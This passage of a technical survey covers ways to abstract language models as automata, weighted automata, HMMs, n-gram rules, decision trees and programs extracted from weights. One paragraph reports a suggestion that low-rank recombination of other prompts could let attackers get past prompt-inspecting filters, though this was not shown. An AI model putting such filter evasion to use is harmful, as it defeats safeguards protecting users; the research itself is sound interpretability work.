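Da Silva and Yovine turn a bracketed string into a tree by giving each opening bracket two branches. One contains what is inside the brackets, and the other contains the matching closing bracket and what follows it. The tree already records which brackets belong together, so a tree automaton with two states can describe balanced brackets of any depth. L* needs little change to learn tree automata. Each row of its table represents a tree, and each column represents a larger tree with a gap where the row's tree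 fits.

An earlier method, VPL*, learned such automata from recurrent networks. It queried the network only on well-matched strings and recorded every ill-matched string as rejected. It also searched the network's hidden states for counterexamples, so it didn't work for transformers. Da Silva and Yovine replaced that search with random trees and wrote a learner that also queries the model on ill-matched strings.

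On 15 grammars whose languages contain only well-matched strings, this made no difference. The learner made 24,228 queries about ill-matched strings, all of which the target rejected, and found the same automata of one to four states as before. It did make a difference for an artificial target that accepts balanced brackets with or without an extra closing bracket in front, where the old approach found two states and the new one found 12.

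One transformer was trained to recognise balanced brackets. A learner that queried it only on well-matched strings produced a two-state automaton and exactly the intended grammar after 136 queries. The new learner, which also queried ill-matched strings, produced 53 states after 13,594 queries. It made 12,001 queries with ill-matched strings, and the transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of them. About half of these accepted strings had too many opening brackets, and the rest had too many closing ones.

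The learner chose its queries in response to earlier answers, so this 79% doesn't estimate how often the transformer accepts ill-matched strings in general. Different trees can also give the same string, so the number of different strings is probably lower. But one accepted ill-matched string is enough to refute the two-state description. The grammar was correct for the strings that VPL* considers but wrong about the model, which had apparently not learned to reject unbalanced brackets.

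### Cost and suitable uses

According to *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025), L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. This bound understates the work for language models, because the number of queries also grows with the size of the alphabet. In the table described in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026), every state prefix and every one-symbol extension needs a cell for each suffix. With three state prefixes and two suffixes, an alphabet of 13 symbols takes about 80 queries, while GPT-2's full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens takes about 300,000.

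Long counterexamples make this worse. In Angluin's version, a counterexample of 100 symbols can add 100 state prefixes, and each prefix needs a row for every symbol that could follow it. That means 1,300 new rows with an alphabet of 13 symbols and about 5 million with GPT-2's vocabulary. Weiss and colleagues used a version that adds one suffix instead. They always returned the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the automaton much larger without making it more accurate.

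Every counterexample leads to at least one new state, so the number of equivalence queries can't exceed the number of states in the smallest exact automaton. With sampling, each equivalence query takes thousands of model runs, and reducing ε by a factor of ten requires ten times as many. Larger models also take longer. With no top-k limit, the two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models took six to seven times as long as the 4-billion-parameter ones.

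L* is therefore most suitable when the task is narrow, with perhaps a dozen symbols, the model gives repeatable answers after any chosen prefix, and its behaviour is expected to need a few dozen states at most. When rare inputs matter, L* has an advantage over fitting an automaton to recorded outputs, because it chooses its own queries and can reach strings that no user has written. It can't make the queries it needs if only logs are available, or if the vendor doesn't let users write the beginning of an answer. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, add that classical automata learning cannot handle systems that keep a running total over an unlimited history, such as a count of requests.

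Someone who only wants to check one property may not need to finish learning the automaton. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* describes a program that checks each proposed automaton against the property straight away and runs any violating string it finds through the network. If the network behaves the same way on that string, the error is real and the user can stop. Otherwise, the string is a counterexample that L* uses to improve the automaton.

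## Fitting weighted automata, n-gram rules and decision trees to a model's outputs

L* is designed to find an exact match, while other methods limit the size of the abstraction and accept some errors. They fit the abstraction to the probabilities a model assigns, text it has generated or its answers on one task.

### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton can be in several states at once, with a number attached to each. *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (Ferreira, Batz and Silva, 2026) defines it by a start vector with one number per state, a square matrix for each symbol, and an end vector. The weight of a string is the product of the start vector, the matrices of the string's symbols in order, and the end vector.

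The following automaton has two states and the start vector (1, 0), so it begins in state 1. The columns for a and b hold the two matrices, and the last column is the end vector. Each row adds up to 1, so the weights are probabilities.

| From | a, to state 1 | a, to state 2 | b, to state 1 | b, to state 2 | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

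For the string ab, multiplying (1, 0) by the matrix for a gives (0.4, 0.2). Multiplying this by the matrix for b gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for state 1 and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 for state 2. Multiplying by the end vector gives 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.052, so the automaton generates ab with probability 5.2%. This is the sum of the probabilities of the three paths through the states that can produce ab.

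A Moore machine that outputs next-token distributions is a weighted automaton in which each symbol leads from each state to only one state. Other weighted automata can represent distributions that no Moore machine matches exactly. Suppose someone tosses a coin to pick one of two machines, both of which write only a's. Before each symbol, the first machine stops with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1. A weighted automaton needs two states for this, one per machine. But the longer the string gets, the more likely it is to come from the second machine, so the probability of stopping falls from 0.300 to 0.243, 0.194 and so on. It approaches 0.1 without ever reaching it, so a Moore machine would need infinitely many states to match it exactly. One with 11 states would be right to within about 0.001.

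### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a language model has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix, and each entry is the probability of the prefix followed by the suffix. For the two machines, its top left corner is:

| Prefix | (empty) | a | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.103 |
| a | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.0677 |
| aa | 0.103 | 0.0677 | 0.0484 |

The third row is 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first, and every later row is the same combination of the two rows before it. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows needed to produce all the others by adding multiples of those rows, so this matrix has rank 2.

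The rank of the matrix equals the smallest number of states a weighted automaton needs. In an automaton with n states, a prefix affects what follows only through its vector of n numbers, so every row is a linear combination of the same n vectors and the rank is at most n. Conversely, one can build an automaton with as many states as the rank by choosing a minimal set of rows whose linear combinations give all the others, and using their prefixes as states. Appending a symbol to one of these prefixes gives another row, which is a linear combination of the chosen rows. The coefficients form the transition matrix for that symbol. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) credits this connection to work from the early 1970s.

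In the example, the states are the empty prefix and a. Reading an a turns the first row into the second, and the second into −0.45 times the first plus 1.4 times the second. The resulting automaton gives every string the right probability, but it has a negative weight and its states no longer correspond to the two machines. Ferreira and colleagues point out that different minimal weighted automata can compute the same function, though they all have the same number of states. A state in a fitted automaton therefore may not mean anything to a reader.

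L*'s observation table is part of such a matrix, with entries of 0 and 1. L* counts the distinct rows, while the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. In the example, no row is a multiple of another, but all the rows are linear combinations of two of them.

With a real network, one chooses some prefixes and suffixes and queries the network to fill in that part of the matrix, which *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models* (2012) calls a sub-block. A singular value decomposition then splits the sub-block into independent patterns and gives each a size, its singular value. Keeping only the r largest patterns leaves a matrix of rank r, from which one can compute an automaton with r states. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (2021) describes this kind of method as efficient and robust to noise.

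The obstacle is the size of the matrix. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose the method for one-layer transformers in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, but they haven't tried it on real transformers. Their matrix has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix up to a chosen length. For the 11 symbols of GPT-2's number task and a maximum length of five, the matrix would have 177,156 rows and 31 billion entries. With GPT-2's full vocabulary, a maximum length of two already gives 2.5 billion rows.

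Their guarantee is also limited. The automaton is exact up to the chosen length if it has as many states as the matrix's rank, but that rank could be as high as the number of strings, which would make the automaton a lookup table. Their proof also turns attention into a recurrent network whose updates depend, from the first step, on the string's last token, so the network would need that token before reading the string.

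### Low rank in large language models

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied a related matrix that contains logits instead of string probabilities. Each row corresponds to a history, the beginning of a text. Each column pairs a future, a piece of text that could follow the history, with a candidate for the token after the future. The entry is the candidate's logit once the model has read the history and then the future, shifted so that the logits of all candidates average zero.

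The experiments used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. In five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the i-th largest singular value of the resulting matrix was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 0.5 in most cases and about 0.536 for OLMo-7b. When α is above 0.5, some fixed rank reaches a given accuracy however large the matrix gets, but when α is below 0.5, the rank has to grow with the matrix. OLMo-1b had an α of only 0.374 before training, so the structure comes from training rather than the network's design.

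But 0.536 is only just above the threshold. In Golowich and colleagues' bound, the relative error is proportional to the rank raised to the power −0.036. Halving the error would therefore take about 200 million times the rank. They also measured the difference between next-token distributions, which is more relevant in practice. This difference fell steadily as they increased the rank from 5 to 500, at a similar rate for matrices of different sizes. "Close to low rank" therefore means that the leading patterns matter most, but there is a long tail of smaller ones.

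This structure lets one continue a prompt by querying the model on others. If a prompt's row is roughly a combination of the rows for other histories, one can feed the model those histories, combine the resulting logits with the same coefficients, draw a token, append it to every history and repeat. Golowich and colleagues generated five 15-token continuations for each of 50 Wikipedia prompts this way. The token distributions were closer to the model's own than those of the same model with a shortened context or from an earlier stage of training. This held even when the other histories were random shuffles of tokens.

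They suggest that attackers might use this to get past filters that inspect prompts. The experiment doesn't demonstrate this, because finding the coefficients required querying the model on the target prompt followed by various futures. They expect a different model could supply the coefficients, but didn't test it.

They also proved that a model has logit rank d exactly when a simple recurrent model with a vector of d numbers can reproduce it. Each token multiplies the vector by a matrix, which may also depend on the position, and another matrix turns the vector into logits. This resembles a weighted automaton, except that the model exponentiates and rescales the logits to get probabilities. An algorithm can learn such a model to any desired accuracy from a polynomial number of logit queries. Learning it efficiently from text samples alone is impossible in the worst case under a standard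 cryptographic assumption. These proofs assume the logit rank is exactly d, while real models have low rank only approximately. The follow-up *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) adds that logits have much more structure than raw probabilities, so a low logit rank doesn't imply a small Hankel rank.

A low logit rank also doesn't imply a small number of discrete states. Suppose a model's logit for a is the number of b's so far minus the number of a's, and its logit for b is the opposite. Each entry of the logit matrix is then, up to sign, the difference between the counts in the history plus the difference in the future, so the rank is at most 2. But the difference in the history can be any integer, and each value gives a different next-token distribution, so no Moore machine with finitely many states is exact. A Moore machine with k states produces at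 most k different rows, so its logit rank is at most k, and a high rank therefore rules out a small exact automaton.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a weighted automaton whose weights are all probabilities. At each step it is in one hidden state, draws a token from that state's distribution, and moves at random to the next state. An HMM generates much worse text than a transformer, but it lets us efficiently compute the probability that the rest of a text will have some property. With a transformer, this would require summing the probabilities of exponentially many continuations.

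Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) combined the two in a system called Ctrl-G, described in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. In their largest experiment, they sampled 5 million texts from TULU2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and fitted an HMM with 32,768 hidden states to them. The HMM has about 2 billion parameters, half of which are probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another.

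The user writes the constraint as a DFA. If the text must contain "gets cold", the DFA needs three states: no progress yet, "gets" just read, and phrase complete. The program works backwards from the last position, where the chance of success is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. For each earlier position and each pair of HMM state and DFA state, it averages the chance of success over the possible next steps. During generation, it multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the HMM's estimate of the chance that the finished text will meet the constraint if that token comes next, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

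For example, the language model might give "the" a probability of 0.6 and "gets" a probability of 0.1, while the HMM puts the chance of success at 0.02 after "the" and 0.3 after "gets". The products are 0.012 and 0.03. If these were the only two options, "gets" would have a probability of 0.71 after rescaling.

A rough fit is enough here because the DFA, not the HMM, tracks the constraint. Any token that makes the constraint impossible to satisfy gets probability 0, however poorly the HMM fits. A poor HMM may steer the text towards the phrase too early or too late, which makes the text awkward but doesn't break the constraint. The wording still comes mostly from the language model.

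In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted an HMM to GPT-2 Large. The HMM made almost identical predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one", although "season" should be much more likely for a coach. They also proved that the information an HMM can carry from the past to the future is at most the logarithm of its number of states, which is 15 bits for 32,768 states.

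They then replaced the HMM's estimate of its current hidden state with one computed from the transformer's internal vector, which lowered perplexity by roughly 10–15%. In a task where each sentence had to include several given words, both the original and modified versions included them every time. The better fit improved only the quality of the text, raising a score for overlap with human-written sentences from 0.290 to 0.321.

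No DFA defines toxicity, so there is no such guarantee for it. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) instead uses the HMM to compute the expected score of a simple classifier over all continuations. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Large, average toxicity fell from 0.254 to 0.016 with a plain HMM and to 0.015 with the improved one.

A simpler alternative is to block only the tokens that make the constraint impossible to satisfy. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) points out that this method allows any token that has a valid completion, however unlikely that completion is. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", a program using this method attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G wrote about a man and a woman walking there.

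Other successors handle more kinds of constraint. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses automata with a stack, which can follow nested brackets to any depth. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) uses nondeterministic automata (NFAs), which can follow several transitions at once and may be far smaller than equivalent DFAs. For example, an NFA with 11 states can check whether the tenth symbol from the end is a 1, but a DFA needs 1,024 states to do so.

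An HMM can also specialise in a particular set of problems. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) fitted one to 1,000 generated continuations of each of 2,000 prefixes from a set of maths problems. Letting the HMM overfit to these problems improved control, because the program used it only on them.

### N-gram rules

An n-gram rule predicts the next token from how often each token followed similar words in a body of text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well several hundred such rules describe a transformer, using counts from its training data. Each rule uses up to seven of the latest tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly these three words, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed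 "the", any word and then "dog".

For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the transformer's. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, the rule's top token matched that of a 160-million-parameter transformer 79% of the time. On Wikipedia, it matched a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer 68% of the time. Both tests used text that the transformers hadn't seen in training.

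Choosing the best rule requires knowing the transformer's prediction, so these figures don't show that the rules can replace the transformer. For this reason, Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation. A rule that can be applied without the transformer did much worse, matching its predictions 56.7% of the time on TinyStories and 43.9% on Wikipedia. That rule uses the longest run of most recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data.

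Having more rules to choose from also raises the score. If every word in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it, the best rule would match every time. Nguyen therefore also measured the distance between the rule's distribution and the transformer's, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. The average distance to the closest rule was 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia. On TinyStories it was 0.74 when the rules used only one token of context, so longer rules describe the transformer better, but even the best ones often miss a substantial part of the distribution.

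Nguyen also trained five transformers on the same stories in different orders. When all five made similar predictions for a context, some rule's prediction was usually close to theirs, even if the context was rare in the training data. This suggests that rules are most likely to work where retrained models agree, though few people could afford to retrain a large model five times to check for agreement.

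The rules are simple to state but need a lot of data. The TinyStories training set has 480 million tokens, so the tables of counts can have billions of rows, far more than the transformer has parameters. Nguyen also expects current language models to go well beyond such rules, for example when writing a rhyming poem on request.

### Decision trees and rule lists for one task

A decision tree is more practical when the model only has to choose among a few answers, such as whether to approve a refund. To fit one, researchers collect inputs, record the model's answers, describe each input by a set of features, and train a tree to predict the answers from those features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that programs searching for the best tree or rule list of a limited size can be used in the same way. Most of these trees and lists only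 have to agree with the model on a finite set of examples.

Suppose 1,000 requests reach the same leaf, for purchases under $100 with no mention of a lawyer. If the model approves 930 of them and refers the other 70 to a person, the leaf's answer is "approve" and its fidelity is 93%. *ReasonX* (2026) uses this fidelity per leaf, which can show a weak branch even when the average is good. If the model referred the 70 because of their tone and no feature records tone, more branches would make the tree harder to read without reliably separating those requests. The tree would need a feature for tone.

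*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a decision tree that imitates a language model that reads reports and chooses recovery actions. Rules start short. When the model's choice differs from a rule's, the program splits the rule at the first feature that differs between the earlier report and the new one. The tree is used without the model only where the model's choices have matched a rule in more than one episode. If the model's choices keep differing from a branch's, the program always sends reports that reach that branch to the model. Two matches are weak evidence, though, since a rule that is wrong in one case out of ten would pass two independent checks 81% of the time.

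A model that samples its answers may also answer the same request differently from run to run. If it refers a certain request 70% of the time, two runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, while a tree that always refers the request agrees with a run 70% of the time. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) divides a surrogate's agreement with the model by the agreement between runs of the model, after adjusting both for how common each answer is. Without this adjustment, the ratio in the example is 1.2. A ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the tree is a perfect copy, because it never reproduces the other 30% of the model's answers.

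*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) notes that test inputs needn't follow the distribution used to fit the surrogate. For example, a tree trained on last year's refund requests should be tested on this year's, and on requests from people seeking refunds they aren't owed.

### Comparing the methods

The results in the table come from different models, texts and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The HMM's 100% is how often the combined system met a constraint, not a fidelity score.

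| Method | Access needed | Size | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton from a Hankel matrix | Probabilities of many chosen strings | As many states as the rank kept | Exact up to a length limit if the rank is right; Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested it on real transformers |
| Low-rank logit model | Logits after chosen texts | Ranks of 5 to 500 tested | Closer to the model than an earlier training checkpoint was |
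| HMM in Ctrl-G | Many samples of generated text | 32,768 states, about 2 billion parameters | 100% of constraints met in Zhang and colleagues' tests |
| Best n-gram rule | Training data and the model's prediction | Several hundred rules, plus tables of counts | Same top token 79% (TinyStories) and 68% (Wikipedia) of the time |
| Fixed n-gram rule | Training data | One rule, plus tables of counts | 56.7% and 43.9% in Nguyen's tests |
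| Decision tree or rule list | The model's answers on one task | Small enough to read, if the features are good | Specific to the task and test inputs |

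## Extracting states, rules and programs from the network's internals

Anyone who has a network's weights can analyse them directly or record the vectors the network computes on the way to an answer, as well as query it. An abstraction built this way might capture how the network gets its answers, in which case it should also hold for untested inputs. Most vendors don't give users this access, so researchers have worked with open models and small networks they trained themselves.

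### Clustering hidden vectors

Researchers first extracted states from recurrent networks. In the 1990s, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the hidden vector into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as a state. Others grouped similar vectors with a clustering algorithm. In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried both approaches on Alpaca-7b, an open chat model from early 2023.

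For every token, a network of this kind produces 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 in total. Song and colleagues first applied principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then divided the remaining space into states, either with a regular grid or by clustering. Every text becomes a path through these states, and counting the steps gives a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. If 200 of the 1,000 steps leaving state 5 go to state 159, that step has a probability of 0.2.

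For a transformer, this is an approximation from the start. A transformer also uses the vectors of all earlier tokens, so two texts in the same state can continue differently because of differences in those vectors that the state doesn't record.

Song and colleagues gave each state in the chain a score. To detect false answers, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. A second language model rated how likely each answer was to be true, and a state's score was the average rating of the answers that passed through it. In one example, Alpaca wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air. The states along this answer had scores such as 0.12 and 0.23, but the score at the word "denser" was 0.01. The average was 0.04, so the method classed the answer as abnormal.

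The other two tasks were to detect sentences in an unusual style, such as Shakespeare's, and adversarial texts, in which someone has changed words to mislead the model. For both, Song and colleagues used the probabilities of the steps, assuming that unusual texts take unusual paths. The table gives the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen abnormal text as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5.

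| Task | Average of 180 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial texts | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| False answers | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The 0.83 is the highest of 180 results, so a user who had to choose a setting in advance should expect a lower score. It also came from a grid with more than 100 billion cells. Even a million vectors would leave over 99.99% of the cells empty, so this chain is closer to a record of paths seen before than to a summary that people could read. The best result for false answers used only 125 states, from three directions with five intervals each.

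Song and colleagues also compared 12 measures of an abstraction's quality. Six concern only the chain, such as how much it compresses the original states, how often new texts reach states it has never seen, and how well it predicts the training paths. None of these correlated with detection performance more strongly than 0.46. The other six concern the scores. The most useful was preciseness, which measures how closely a state's score matches the scores of the individual vectors in it. Its correlation with performance was between 0.81 and 0.95. A compact chain that covers new texts well may therefore be useless for detection. Preciseness can't replace scored examples of the behaviour, because measuring it requires them.

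### Are there finite states to find?

A clustering algorithm returns clusters whether or not the network has distinct states, so its output isn't evidence that they exist.

Park and Choi define types of input by their observed outcomes. They also propose that a model handles all inputs of one type with the same internal component, which they call a lifted state. If this is right, correcting the model on some of these inputs should affect the others. Park and Choi taught seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to label multiples of 2 and 5 as positive and multiples of 3 as negative. They left out multiples of 4, which the models then generally labelled as positive. Next, they taught the models that multiples of 4 are negative, while repeating the earlier examples. Accuracy fell more on the other even numbers than on multiples of 5, which have the same label but follow a different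 rule.

This fits the hypothesis, but Park and Choi didn't measure any activations. A learner without discrete states would probably behave much the same way if it treated similar inputs similarly, since 14 looks more like 44 than 35 does.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) examined the activations of small transformers trained on text generated by hidden Markov models. Because they knew how the text was generated, they knew an ideal predictor would track the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next, and 1/3 to this 1 being the random digit, in which case a 0 comes next. If the next digit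 is another 1, it must be the random one, and the reader then knows the position for certain.

Predicting only the next token doesn't require the full belief state. After either 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit following it is always 0 if the prefix was 01, and usually 1 if it was 10. Prefixes with the same next-symbol probabilities can therefore need different states, as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

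Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the belief state from the activations. For a process with three hidden states, they found a two-dimensional part of the last layer's 64-dimensional vectors that closely reproduced the ideal beliefs. The fit held when they used only 20% of the data for the regression, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which text. Another process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same next-token prediction. Here they had to combine the activations of all layers. Distances between the resulting points matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next token. The regression shows that this information is present in the activations,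 but not whether the network uses it.

The process with three hidden states is a problem for clustering, because its belief states form a fractal with infinitely many points. The activations have the same shape, so clustering would cut them into arbitrary pieces. A weighted automaton with three states describes this process exactly, but a Moore machine would need infinitely many, as it would for the two machines chosen by a coin toss.

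Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, chose tasks designed to have finitely many states. One task resembles the five-cups problem but has 60 possible arrangements instead of 120. A transformer similar to GPT-2 learned to write down the current arrangement after each move. To find the components responsible, Zhang and colleagues replaced a component's activation with its activation on a different prompt and measured how the answer probabilities changed. The late feedforward layers, which process each position separately, were especially important.

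Each of the 60 states can arise from 60 combinations of a previous state and a move. Many neurons in the last feedforward layer were active mainly on the combinations that lead to one particular state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90.0% of the neurons in this layer to a state, compared with 79.6% one layer earlier and 38.7% two layers earlier. They also report scores of nearly 100% on two other measures, which test whether different prompts that lead to the same state activate similar neurons and whether similar prompts that lead to different states activate different ones.

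This is good evidence that the network contains something like the automaton's transition table. But the network had learned to write each state as a token, so the text stores the state between steps. Neurons near the output that raise the score of one particular token are also unsurprising. A chat model that never names its states may not contain such a clear structure.

### Rules for attention heads

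Rules can describe what makes a small part of the network respond, without identifying states of the whole network. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts such rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on the names of Canadian cities. Each rule specifies which features in the text turn a feature in the head's output on or off.

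The simplest kind of rule is a skip-gram rule, which applies when one feature occurs anywhere before another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. An absence rule suppresses an output, such as "English" when the city is Montreal. The result of a counting rule depends on how often something occurs. For example, one feature in GPT-2's first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

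Absence rules arise because attention to one token takes weight away from the others. Friedman and colleagues found a feature that activates at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears in the text, "com" attends to it more strongly than to "://", which suppresses the feature. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and those texts wouldn't reveal this exception.

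To find the rules, Friedman and colleagues computed two scores from the weights. The value score measures how much an input feature promotes the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly one input feature makes the head attend to another. The dictionary's 24,576 features form about 604 million pairs, so the researchers kept only the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 features that most strongly make the head attend to it. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how sensitive the output feature was to each pair on a small sample of text. The resulting description lists the top pairs and predicts that the output feature is active if any of them occurs.

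About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the sampled features well. Features in later layers were harder to describe and needed more rules, perhaps because the dictionary fit those layers poorly. Their rules are also harder to read because they refer to other features that need descriptions of their own, while first-layer rules translate directly into words.

Absence rules were common. The paper gives two different figures for the share of first-layer features that have one, over a quarter and over a third, and reports that a majority of features across all layers do. When Friedman and colleagues added the distracting word to the beginning of a text, the feature became less active, and adding more copies reduced its activity further.

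The test of the skip-gram rules was fairly lenient. The positive examples were the texts on which a feature was most active, and the negative examples were random texts on which it was inactive. Random texts rarely contain near misses such as a Twitter address, so a list of rules that leaves out the exception could still score well. Describing all 144 heads this way, with 100 rules for each of the 2,048 features per head, would take about 29 million rules, and these wouldn't cover the feedforward layers.

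### From weights to programs

A program can be shorter than a list of rules because it can apply the same instruction at every position. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. "Select" determines which positions attend to which others, "aggregate" combines information from the selected positions, and elementwise operations represent what the feedforward layers compute.

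A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can use these networks to test extraction methods because they already know which program each network implements. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions two collections for this purpose, with 121 and 86 programs. Compiled weights differ from trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained network.

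Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoided this problem in *Learning Transformer Programs* by training networks that people can read as programs. During training, they allowed only weights that correspond to a valid RASP program, with hard attention and variables that take values from a fixed list. This makes extraction easy, but the method requires training a new network, so it can't explain an existing language model.

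In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered programs from small transformers they had trained in the ordinary way. They first translated the whole network into a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if linear operations can replace the network's normalisation steps without changing its behaviour. But the resulting program can be enormous, because the translation treats each path through the layers separately. A one-layer network with four heads takes 56 lines, and a four-layer one takes 16,201,616.

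They then remove lines and, where possible, replace learned matrices with simple standard ones, checking that the program still gives the same answers as the network. Both of these networks had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and both programs shrank to three lines that compute how often each character occurs and output the most frequent one.

To copy a string without repeated tokens, the program uses attention twice. First, it records at each position which token came just before. Then it finds the position where the recorded token matches the current one, and outputs the token at that position. For example, suppose the string is "d b a c" and the program has just written b. It finds the a, because b came before it, and writes a next. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism in language models, and call it an induction head.

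The program for brackets nested up to four deep has four lines. It computes the proportions of opening and closing brackets in the text so far. It allows another opening bracket if there are fewer than four unclosed ones, a closing bracket if there is at least one, and the end of the string if there are none. An automaton for this language would instead have a state for each depth. The two descriptions are equivalent in theory, but in a very long string, one extra bracket barely changes the proportions, so the network may start to make mistakes that the automaton gives no reason to expect.

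Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted a recovery as successful if the program matched all of the network's relevant predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The networks handled the longer strings on eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on 14 formal languages. They recovered programs for all eight tasks and nine of the languages. No recovery succeeded in the six other cases, where the networks failed on longer strings. These results support the account, also reported by Lin and Barcelo, that transformers generalise to longer strings when a short counting program can solve the task.

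Huang and colleagues think the networks in those six cases used more tangled methods, for which no short program exists. That is plausible, but failing to recover a program doesn't prove it. The extraction method also failed on five languages where the network did generalise. For brackets nested three deep, it failed because linear operations couldn't replace the normalisation steps.

The networks had at most four layers and used an older kind of position encoding. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model is equivalent to a simple program, but suggest that it may contain short programs for individual tasks.

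### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Most of these methods leave out whatever seems unimportant on a sample of inputs, but what they leave out may matter on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this by simplifying networks and running them on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of brackets nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the second layer has to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket.

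Friedman and colleagues ran the network on 1,000 training strings and collected the vectors that determine this layer's attention. They simplified the vectors in two ways, by keeping only the main directions or by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster. They then ran the network with the simplified vectors and compared its predictions with those of the original.

With four directions, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original almost 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the original was about 75% accurate. A simplified version with eight directions did worse, and got some cases wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The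 main directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These are enough for many familiar strings, but the original network also uses finer differences.

A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's soft attention with hard attention, a simplification that doesn't depend on any sample. The simplified model matched the original well except on deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. An analysis that assumes hard attention could therefore miss some of the original's mistakes.

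They also trained four-layer networks to predict the next character of Java code, tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and simplified one attention head at a time. Agreement was consistently lower in the unfamiliar languages. The gap was largest for a head that helps to repeat names from earlier in the code, apparently an induction head. When they reduced its vectors from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, and there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting.

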